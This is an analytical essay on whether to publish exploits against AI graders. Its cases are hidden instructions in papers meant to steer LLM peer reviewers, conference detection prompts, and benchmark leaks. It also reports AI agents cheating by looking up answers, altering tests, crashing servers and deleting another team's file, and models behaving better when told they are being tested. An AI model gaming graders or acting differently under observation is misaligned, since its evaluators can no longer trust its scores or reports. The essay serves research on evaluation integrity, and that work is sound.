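In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Nature* then counted 18 such papers. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) also found 18 and sorted them by the kind of instruction they contained.

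| What the hidden text asks for | Papers | Repeated wording |
|---|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 | Seven share one text, two share another, and one adds a short opening to the first |
| A recommendation to accept | 3 | All three share one text |
| Both | 2 | Both join the same two texts from the rows above |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 | All three share one long text |

By this count, 17 of the 18 papers share the full text of their hidden instructions with at least one other. A few of the matches may come from a single research group, but most probably don't, because the papers come from a range of institutions. Lin concludes that authors were sharing templates.

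### What the copies show about cause

Seven of the 18 papers contain the line from Lorraine's post word for word, and an eighth adds only a few words to it. The long outline may have come from Ye and colleagues' research paper instead, because it contains a distinctive phrase that Lin quotes from that paper.

The dates are also consistent with copying from Lorraine's post. An arXiv identifier shows the month a paper first appeared, and 12 of the 18 papers date from January 2025 or later. The other six are older than the post, but for each of them Lin lists a revised version as the one containing the hidden text. The identifiers don't date revisions, so they can't prove that every author added the text after the post. Smithsonian magazine dates one example to December 2024, a month after the post.

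In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviewed an anonymous researcher who had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in a paper after getting the idea from a post on X. The researcher did not consult the paper's co-authors and learned that this was a problem only when a conference rejected the paper for misconduct.

So publicity almost certainly led some people to use the trick, but no one knows how many would have used it anyway. The researcher Arvind Narayanan had already shown in March 2023 that invisible text on a personal webpage could mislead Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and job applicants soon began hiding instructions in their résumés. An author who had seen either example and suspected a reviewer of using an LLM could have thought of the trick independently.

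The similar wording is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lin found the papers by searching for phrases already in circulation. That kind of search mostly finds copies, and it would probably have missed an instruction that an author had written from scratch.

Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" describes people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. These authors fit it only loosely, because any computer scientist can write a sentence asking for a good review. The post probably gave them the idea, or the impression that others were already doing it, more than a new ability. So leaving out the exact line would have prevented little, as with Zhao and colleagues' contentless answers. It might have stopped the least committed authors, who pasted the line in without much thought.

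It is also unclear how much harm the copies did. Lin reports that hidden text could raise review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 in an experiment by Ye and colleagues. But in Lin's own tests, hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked the LLM for criticism. Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers got a better review because of its hidden text.

### Why 18 is a lower bound

The hidden text could help authors only in the copy that reviewers saw, which conferences keep private, so authors had good reason to remove it before posting a paper publicly. The 18 papers are the ones whose authors forgot to remove it. Deleting the text later didn't hide it, because arXiv keeps old versions and their source files. Gelman noticed that some authors had quietly replaced their papers with clean copies while the originals stayed online.

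Conferences can check submitted files that outsiders can't see. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI, found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers in a preliminary search of its 2025 submissions, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. The document gives no exact number and no count for rejected papers. The anonymous researcher's paper also came to light through a conference's own checks, because the text was in the file sent for review.

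In July 2025, Lin also found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But in November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reported that a publisher had retracted a biomechanics paper over a hidden prompt. It also reported that Nick Brown of Linnaeus University in Sweden had found such a prompt in a preprint on SSRN, one of the sites Lin had searched. The journal version of that paper no longer contained the prompt.

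Brown found the preprint through an ordinary search for typical wording. A published exploit gives people gaming reviews text to paste, but it also gives everyone else text to search for, and those who paste it unchanged are the easiest to catch. Gelman urged conferences to run this kind of search on their stored submissions. They could have done so soon after Lorraine's post, but ICML learned of the possibility only after it had chosen its papers for 2025, at least several months later.

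### The authors' defense and ICML's ruling

Some authors said they were setting a trap. A professor at Waseda University in Japan, who co-wrote one of the papers, told Nikkei Asia that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI." The anonymous researcher compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals food, since nothing happens unless someone breaks the rules. *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, makes a similar argument and calls the practice a sting operation.

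The grievance behind this defense is real. The anonymous researcher told Mamano about an earlier rejection that probably rested on an LLM's review. The reviewer stopped responding to follow-up messages, and the editors did not find a replacement. But unlike hot sauce, which punishes the thief, a hidden request for praise rewards the author, and the reviewer submits a favorable report that nobody has reason to question.

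Lin answers that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper. That would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 texts contained instructions that served the author. The anonymous researcher conceded that a harmless instruction would have been safer in hindsight, but objected that a reviewer would notice anything odd and work around it. An instruction to add an inconspicuous phrase would meet that objection, and ICML later used one.

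In an early version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct and said the prompts' wording showed an intent to manipulate. In the published version, Lin calls it a "questionable research practice", a less serious category, and allows that some authors may have copied the text naively. That seems fair to people like the anonymous researcher, whose conference had no explicit rule against hidden prompts at the time.

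ICML took a stricter position in a statement added to its ethics page on July 11, 2025, which calls it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt meant to get a favorable review from an LLM. ICML didn't allow its reviewers to use LLMs, but it said this was no excuse, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer shouldn't accept it. The statement explicitly permits hidden prompts meant to detect LLM use.

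The bribery comparison is better than the hot sauce one because it accounts for the other authors competing for a place at the conference, who have done nothing wrong. Under the 2026 rules of another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), hiding such a prompt is attempted collusion, and both author and reviewer are responsible if it produces a favorable review.

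ICML didn't reject the accepted papers it had caught, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. It contacted the authors and reported the cases to its board. One author at KAIST, a South Korean university, had already told Nikkei Asia that the prompt was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the conference.

The first round of publicity reached authors eight months before ICML had a rule, and some of them copied the trick. The second reached universities and conferences, and a withdrawal, a ruling and a promise of guidelines from KAIST followed within weeks. A private warning to the main conferences in November 2024 would have given them time to write a rule and search their submissions before the idea spread. There were only a few such conferences to warn, whereas a vulnerable LLM might have a great many products built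 on it.

### ICML turns the trick on its reviewers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid instructions of its own in every submission to its 2026 conference. Reviewers had agreed to one of two policies: one banned LLMs entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. ICML assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

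The organizers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the file for any LLM reading it to include both phrases in its review. There are more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right two by chance. The organizers also read every flagged review to rule out cases where the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

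The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, which explains why ordinary AI-text detectors are a poor basis for punishment. Reviewers may write more like LLMs as they read more LLM text, and even a small error rate adds up over thousands of reviews. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human-written reviews, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation among *N* of them is

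1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *N* is 10,000, the expected number of false accusations is ten, and at least one is almost certain. ICML put the chance of its own method producing at least one false accusation at 0.0001 across all the reviews written under the ban.

ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal", meaning they were reviewing because they had a paper of their own under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

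### How many people act on public knowledge?

The organizers describe the measure as easy to avoid, especially for someone who knows about it, and it was public for almost the entire review period. They suspect it caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the file to an LLM and pasted in the result. Those reviewers had much to lose and could have avoided being caught by paying a little attention to the news in their field, but at least 506 people either hadn't heard about the measure or didn't act on what they'd heard.

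That is evidence that a defense can still work once people can read about it. But it doesn't show that most rule-breakers ignored the news, because anyone who used the news to avoid detection would not appear in the count. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey by one of the organizers, in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. This gives some idea of how many rule-breakers the measure missed.

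If that share held for everyone under the ban, the 506 people caught would be all the rule-breakers in a group of about 2,250. ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers. If the ban covered 8,000 of them, a figure assumed here for illustration, about 1,800 would have broken it, more than three times the number caught.

The gap has several possible causes. Some reviewers may have read about the hidden text and avoided it. Others may have used an LLM only to explain a proof or fix their grammar, which breaks the ban but wouldn't normally put the phrases into a review. An LLM could have failed to follow the instruction, although in the organizers' tests most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The survey can't distinguish between these causes, and its 1,486 respondents, who included reviewers under both policies, may not be typical.

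Lin's 18 papers came from authors who forgot to remove the evidence, and ICML's 506 reviewers were those who left it in their reviews. Both counts therefore cover only careless people and omit anyone who used public information skillfully. It would be a mistake to treat the small number of known copies as proof that publishing an exploit is safe, or to assume that everyone who could benefit from one will use it.

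Partial uptake affects attackers and defenders differently, and this applies to other graders too. A detection measure is still useful if half its targets learn to avoid it, while a published exploit can do serious damage with only a few users if they matter enough, such as a company near the top of a leaderboard. In peer review, 18 dishonest authors among many thousands mainly harm the papers they displaced.

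### Secrecy and trust at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used a similar measure in 2026 but tried not to publicize it. The conference bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, though they may use chatbots for background research. Its organizers told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention."

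Reviewers found the hidden instructions anyway. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which revealed some of the hidden text. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, saw the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in her own submission. People were soon discussing it on Reddit, and The Transmitter printed two of the telltale phrases.

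If NeurIPS did use the same phrases in every paper, that leak matters more than anything ICML's reviewers could have learned from one another. Anyone could delete those phrases from a review without looking for the hidden text, and a person might write one of them by chance. ICML's random pairs avoid both problems. Knowing the method doesn't reveal the phrases for a particular paper, although a reviewer who looks can still find the instruction.

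Silence also put innocent authors at risk. Auer rejected the first paper he read because he thought its authors had planted the text, and withdrew the flag only after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. He suspects other reviewers have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organizers said they were replying to everyone who noticed the prompts to tell them not to penalize the papers, but that doesn't help authors whose reviewers never ask.

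Auer objects more broadly that a trap assumes bad faith and "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Reviewers are mostly unpaid, and a conference that treats them as suspects may find fewer willing to help. Atito adds that the method punishes reviewers for problems that extend well beyond them. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers at ICML had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Shah has a stake in the method, and people whose papers ICML had just rejected may have been reluctant to complain to its organizers.

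ICML has the better claim to have acted fairly, because its reviewers had specifically agreed not to use LLMs. But rejecting a paper punishes every co-author for what one reviewer did, and the benefit to other authors is uncertain. In Dudík's randomized comparison, scores and final decisions were almost the same under the ban and the permissive policy. That makes it harder to claim that the ban protected authors from bad decisions, but it doesn't show that LLM-written reviews are as good as human ones, because many people broke both sets of rules.

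Instead of setting traps, ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. It told the senior researchers overseeing each paper which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely LLM-written, and they weighed this alongside other signs of a poor review. Detectors make more mistakes than ICML's method, so it was sensible not to make penalties automatic. The approach also needs no secrecy. ICLR doesn't report how many reviews it flagged or how many of those turned out to be poor.

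A conference that still prefers hidden prompts could tell its reviewers that every paper contains them and keep only the phrases secret. Some reviewers would then take more care to avoid detection, and others would probably stop using an LLM, which is the rule's purpose. Reviewers would have no reason to mistake the organizers' text for an author's attempt to cheat. ICML's results suggest that the prompts would still catch many reviewers.

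## Agent benchmarks: when the model itself reads what was published

At least 506 of ICML's reviewers missed or ignored public news of the hidden instructions. An AI agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as a search engine or a command line, may read more thoroughly. It can encounter a published text in its training data or find it online during a test. Anthropic has reported that a model taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, sometimes recognized that it was being tested and searched for information about the test.

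Published text that an agent reads might give the answer to a task or describe a way to fool the grader. Most of the evidence on agents is about answers, which are often public because benchmarks reuse bugs and puzzles that people have already solved.

### The SWE-bench leak

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, the agent gets a report of the bug and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it. The agent then writes a fix, which has to pass tests the agent can't see. But the programmers' fix is public, like the rest of the project's code.

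According to a September 2025 report on the benchmark's public issue tracker, some agents were finding the real fix inside the test environment, which still contained later versions of the code. In *Background*, part of its study of cheating by AI agents, the US standards agency NIST credits the benchmark's users with the discovery.

This was full disclosure, since anyone could read the report before the repair reached every copy of the benchmark. The maintainers were already distributing repaired test environments when the story spread later that month. They had tried to remove the later versions of the code but had missed some. They said that only recent models used the leak, and only in a small share of runs. At first, though, they had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check past runs.

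Outsiders could check for themselves, because the leaderboard's public files include logs of what each agent did. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives this as a reason for evaluators to share their logs. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched NIST's own logs for a related problem and found that in at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, an agent had succeeded by getting later versions of the code online.

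Reporting the leak publicly probably did little harm. Agents were finding the fixes without having read about the leak, and the report almost certainly came too late to be in the training data of any model tested that month. A developer could have told an agent to look for the fix, but the public logs would have shown it.

### The same leak in the next benchmark

OpenAI later stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro for the time being, but SWE-Bench Pro's public test environments had the same kind of leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the leak's effect by testing models with and without the later code. Removing that code lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, and two other models lost between three and four points.

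The problem went beyond these two benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks or online lookups. Poolside repaired its own copies and sent the fixes to the maintainers. The 2025 report had led to a quick repair of one benchmark, but no central body existed to warn the maintainers of the others.

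Removing the later code from the test environment doesn't help if the agent can find it online. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a model that copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site that hosted the fixes, the model still passed 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114. So it could have solved about two-thirds of them without copying, but nobody could have known which ones from its original score.

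Their revised benchmark cuts agents off from the internet and grades each fix in a clean copy of the test environment. The team also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, an effort in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems. Most of that work dealt with other defects, such as tests that checked for things missing from the instructions. The paper describes some ways to forge a pass, but the team sensibly released it with a version of the benchmark that blocks them. Anyone still running the original version remains exposed.

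### An audit that named the benchmarks

Two months before the SWE-bench report, Zhu and colleagues published a more systematic way to look for such flaws, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether only an agent with the intended skill can complete a task, whether the grader's result reflects what the agent achieved, and whether the developers acknowledge the benchmark's limits. One item is to isolate agents completely from the correct answers.

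The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and named them all. Seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had unreliable grading, and eight came with no acknowledgment of their weaknesses. On SWE-Lancer, another test of programming, an agent could score 100% without solving anything because it could alter the tests. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. OSWorld, a test of using a computer, instead understated one agent's score on its web-browser tasks by 28 points because the websites had changed.

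The team also used the checklist to find and fix two grading errors in CVE-Bench, a test of attacking known flaws in web software. The fixes removed an overestimate of 33 points. This is good evidence that the checklist can lead to repairs, but some of the researchers had built CVE-Bench and could change it at once. Other users had to update their own versions. When NIST examined its version later that year, agents had succeeded in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the server, which was not the intended task. NIST was still working to adopt a newer version with better-protected servers.

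Naming the benchmarks helped anyone choosing a model by its score. The level of detail is harder to judge, because the paper explains the SWE-Lancer flaw in enough detail for a reader to exploit it. The team's blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, goes further and invites people to submit exploits and fixes to a public repository. Maintainers can then find an exploit and its fix in one place, but an agent with internet access can find them too, and a future model may train on them. It would be safer to accept exploits privately and publish them once the benchmark is fixed.

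### Searching for solutions during a test

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents look for published answers. They gave 22 models from seven developers 23 puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden code. The puzzles come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and their solutions are online. The agents had web search tools.

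Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 logs. An LLM judge and a pattern-matching program checked every log, and a person settled the cases where they still disagreed.

| Instruction | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Do not cheat | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
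| A detailed list of banned actions, with automatic failure for breaking the rules | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The second row covers only 21 models, because one stopped working under that instruction.

When given no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 161 of the 167 attempts that involved cheating included a web search. But nobody had told these agents not to search, and the study counted any search for a particular puzzle or competition as cheating, even if the agent found nothing useful. The 37.1% is therefore better evidence of a flawed test than of dishonest models. Hamin and Edelman similarly define cheating by whether it undermines the measurement.

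The figure also doesn't mean that 37.1% of passes depended on cheating. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them cleanly, which the paper describes as a fivefold inflation of its score. But when told not to cheat, it passed 11, nine of them cleanly. Chance can change a model's result on about four puzzles, too few to explain the rise from two clean passes to nine. GPT-5.4 could evidently solve most of these puzzles itself but had looked for help because it was available. Discarding every pass that involved a search can therefore understate a model's ability, and retesting the model with searching forbidden or blocked is better.

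Some of the clean passes may also have depended on published solutions, which had been online for two years or more, long enough to enter the models' training data. A log may not show whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced a memorized one.

These rates are far higher than those in earlier audits. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of their Cybench runs. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating may have lowered the rates in other evaluations, but NIST says its instructions for Cybench had not banned looking up solutions. Other differences probably explain more of the gap than such rules do. NIST tested older models and found such lookups only in runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. It counted only successful attempts, and its agents had to search using general coding tools, while Dreadnode's had tools made for searching.

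The strictest instruction cut the number of attempts with a web search from 161 to 25. But attempts in which the agent looked for the answer in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this that hadn't before. Both instructions listed places where the agent must not look, which may have given some agents the idea of looking there. The numbers are too small to tell, but anyone writing such a rule should consider whether it shows agents where to find answers.

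Kouremetis and colleagues recommend these instructions as a free first step, but not as a replacement for technical controls. NIST has decided to run its coding tests entirely offline. It lets agents install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests, because real security researchers consult documentation and a total ban could make a model seem less capable than it is.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

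In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested cheated on hacking tasks. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). By December, some newer models were doing much better on a different test. The safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report on the same results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

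The low rates therefore apply to two developers' models, not to new models in general. They also can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's, because Dreadnode's mostly reflect web searches, while Gray Swan's scenarios test for actions such as tampering with a scoring system. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using.

Other results give reason to be cautious about low scores. *CheatBench* (2026), another test of this behavior, found cheating to be common among the agents it tested. According to the paper, a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted." A model may also behave better when it knows it is taking a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that had tempted it to cheat. It took the shortcut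 in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the setting was part of a benchmark. Adding the same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

The researcher calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single setting. If they hold up, a model that has read a test's published scenarios might recognize them and behave better during the test than it ordinarily does. Evaluators would then have a reason to keep some scenarios private, even ones that contain no exploit.

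### Training on documents about reward hacking

Reading about reward hacking in general could also affect a model, even if it learns no particular answer or exploit. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in January 2025. They had an AI model write two large collections of fictional documents, one describing a Claude that always hacks its reward when it can and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. The team continued training several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged shortcuts.

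| Model | Reward hacking before | After the "always" documents | After the "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Smaller models mostly followed the same pattern, with two exceptions. One didn't hack more after the "always" documents, and another, which often failed to stay on task, didn't hack less after the "never" documents.

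The most serious behavior the team measured, tampering with the tests in a coding exercise, remained rare. Attempts rose from 0.02% to 0.09% after training on the "always" documents, then fell to about zero after the kind of further training that developers use before release. Some milder effects persisted, including a greater tendency to give answers that matched the user's politics.

This is weak evidence against publishing an attack paper. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of text. Assuming 15,000 tokens per research paper, that is as much text as about 3,900 papers, all repeating the same claims about the model and placed at the end of its early training. One paper among all the text in ordinary training data would have far less influence. The documents also described Claude, whereas an attack paper mostly describes a grader. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary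 and say it raises no immediate safety concern for current models.

They also released both collections in full, including the documents that had made models hack more. This lets other researchers repeat the experiment, but it could also put the text into another developer's training data. The later training in the experiment suggests that most of the harm would not last.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, advises people to limit public discussion of AI threats that are very novel, hard to think of or potentially catastrophic, and to share the rest openly. Few weaknesses in graders fit that description. For example, agents had found the SWE-bench leak before anyone reported it.

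A later Anthropic experiment, summarized in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, comes closer to the case of a published exploit. The researchers added documents about specific ways to game a grader to a model's training data, where they made up 1% of the total. They then trained the model on real coding tasks whose graders had those weaknesses. The model learned to game the graders and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

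That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that the loophole a model exploits first depends partly on what it already tends to write. Published exploits in the training data could make a model more likely to try them. But if a developer has fixed the grader, the model gains nothing from trying them.

### Canary strings and answers on request

Benchmark developers add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file, usually with a request not to train on any document that contains it. AI companies can then search their training data for the string and remove the matching files. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a marked file. Researchers could also add a canary string to a paper that prints a working exploit.

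The method works only if companies choose to filter their data, and only on copies that keep the string. Someone who discusses a puzzle in a blog post or translates its solution will usually leave the string out. A model's failure to complete the string is also weak evidence that it never saw the text, since it may have read an unmarked copy. Programmers had published the fixes used in SWE-bench before the benchmark existed, when nobody had a reason to mark them. The string also doesn't stop an agent from reading a marked page during a test.

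NIST suggests that developers could share solutions only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, has chosen the first approach. During development, its agents had access to a private repository that contained the answers, and a few agents retrieved them. The developers now plan to give the full set only to researchers who ask for it.

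Gated release suits answers like these better than Li and colleagues' attack sequences, which a company could easily rebuild with the published search. No such search recovers the answers to a new set of questions, although an agent may still work them out honestly. Gating does little for Cybench, however, because other people have already put the solutions online.

Restricting solutions can also make it harder for defenders to detect cheating. NIST's automated reviewers spotted cheating more reliably when they could compare the agent's work with the intended solution. NIST therefore wants developers to distribute solutions in a consistent format that software can read, but this would also make leaked solutions easier for an agent to use.

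There is a similar tension in Zhu and colleagues' checklist, which includes both publishing the data and grading code and protecting the benchmark from contamination. Developers could apply NIST's compromise for logs to tasks too, publishing a representative sample and keeping the rest for testing. Outsiders could then check how the grader works, but they would have to trust the developer that the hidden tasks are similar.

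## Whether withholding a working exploit weakens a finding

When a benchmark developer keeps some tasks hidden, outsiders have to take the developer's word for how the grader handles them. Readers are in a similar position when researchers report an attack but keep the working exploit to themselves. The case against withholding it is a short argument:

1. Readers have good reason to trust a finding if other people have tested it in ways that could have exposed a mistake, and it has held up.
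2. Those people need materials to test it with.
3. So withholding the materials gives readers less reason to trust the finding.

How much a successful check should raise trust depends on how often a false claim would also pass it:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance that a true claim passes ÷ chance that a false claim passes)

Withholding a working exploit can leave readers with only the researchers' own check, which is weaker evidence than an outside one, though it doesn't make the reported weakness less likely to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the weakness is as likely to be real as not. If 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones would pass an outside check, passing it raises the chance that the weakness is real to 90%. Researchers checking their own work tend to repeat their own mistakes. If 60% of false claims would pass their check, and still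 90% of true ones, passing it raises the chance only to 60%, close to where the reader started.

Readers may trust a finding even less if they take the withholding as a sign of a fragile result, since a team with such a result has a motive to hide the details. Withholding therefore looks worse when the team gives no reason for it.

The weakest step is the second. Different checks need different materials, and only the people doing the checking need to have them.

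### Existence, size and scope

Suppose a team reports that a certain kind of text gets bad essays top marks from an LLM judge. The team is probably claiming that the weakness exists, that it has a certain size (say, the text works on 80% of bad essays) and that it has a certain scope (most judges of this type share it).

The existence of an exploit is the easiest thing to confirm. One trustworthy person outside the team can do it in an afternoon by submitting a few bad essays with the exploit text and a few without it, then comparing the marks.

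Showing how effective an attack is requires a full record of the trials, including the failures, and a clear account of how the team chose and scored them. If the attack text worked on 80 of 100 essays, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 71% to 87%. That interval accounts only for chance, and scoring can introduce much larger errors. In research on jailbreak prompts, for example, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that existing scoring methods significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were compared with human judgments.

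*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists what researchers should report so that others can assess a success rate. They should give the evaluator's version and prompts, explain how they processed its scores and selected the test requests, and show how much the results vary between complete runs. They should also disclose whether the evaluator that measured the final result also helped guide the attack. Researchers can publish most of this without releasing the exploit.

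The paper also warns that two evaluators can report the same success rate and still disagree about individual responses. In the extreme case, one counts the first 50 of 100 responses as successes and the other counts the last 50, so both report 50% but disagree about every response. A checker needs the individual verdicts to discover this, and the responses themselves to decide which evaluator is right.

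Withholding a working exploit most weakens claims about how widely a finding holds, because no single team can test every judge, subject and later version. For example, Zhao and colleagues' results conflict with Li and colleagues' on the same specialized judges, which came to light because the contentless answers were public. By contrast, readers can tell from the published tables alone that *Context Over Content* overstates its average effect.

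### A toxin that other scientists couldn't test

A dispute in biology shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health and their colleagues reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. None of the antitoxins for the seven known types had stopped it in mice. The researchers asked the Journal of Infectious Diseases to leave out the toxin's gene sequence until an antitoxin was available, so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database but made an exception, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

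The journal's editors expected the team to share the material with reputable scientists, but NPR (2014) found that this mostly hadn't happened. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011, to see whether existing treatments worked against it, but didn't receive it until January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Germany, asked repeatedly for the sequence and didn't get it. He suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody could properly assess the discovery without the materials.

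The health department had also told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. It later admitted that this was untrue.

The claim began to change once other scientists had the strain. In December 2014 the CDC's Robert Tauxe told reporters that the toxin appeared to be a natural hybrid and not a new threat, according to KRCU Public Radio (2014). That month, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence, knowing from the CDC's early results that an existing antitoxin worked. In June 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues reported that available antitoxins fully blocked the toxin in mice and in cell cultures. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team might have used an older antitoxin that had weakened, but called this a guess.

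Later studies complicated the picture. The strain produces two toxins, which complicates any test on it, so Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, including Johnson, disabled the gene for the other toxin and purified the disputed one in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016). Available antitoxins neutralized it, and it was much less potent in mice than a standard botulinum toxin, though surprisingly active in cultured nerve cells. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), by Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, noted that neutralizing it took about 500 times as much of the standard antitoxin as neutralizing the standard toxin. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* gives a range from 20 to more than 500 times, depending on the antitoxin. Scientists still disagreed about what to call the toxin.

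The California team was right that the strain made an unusual toxin, but wrong that its result held for every available antitoxin. It also overstated the problem, since the toxin was harder to treat than most but not untreatable.

The team withheld the sequence because it believed the toxin was untreatable, which was the claim others most needed to check. The same circular problem can arise when researchers say an exploit is too dangerous to show anyone. The danger depends on the exploit's size and scope, which readers can't judge while the evidence is hidden.

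The case doesn't show that the team should have published the sequence. One of the journal's reviewers thought immediate release was too risky and suggested holding back the whole paper for a year or two. The CDC could test the treatments without any public release because it needed only the strain. The problem was how long qualified people had to wait for it. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US advisory board on biosecurity, praised the journal for leaving out the dangerous detail but argued that the team could have shared both the strain and the sequence in confidence much earlier.

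Researchers have even less excuse for such a delay when the exploit is against a grader. The grader's owner can test it in minutes, without a secure laboratory, and mishandling it would do far less harm.

### Thirteen defenses and their authors

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) handled outside checks much better in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo, changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The team chose 13 published defenses against such inputs and broke all of them.

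Each defense had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and nearly all of the authors had tested theirs against attacks meant to be tailored to it, but those tests were too weak. This supports the first step of the argument, because the claims had passed their authors' checks and failed an outside one. It also supports the second step, because the code for every defense was available, publicly or on request, and the team studied it to find the weaknesses.

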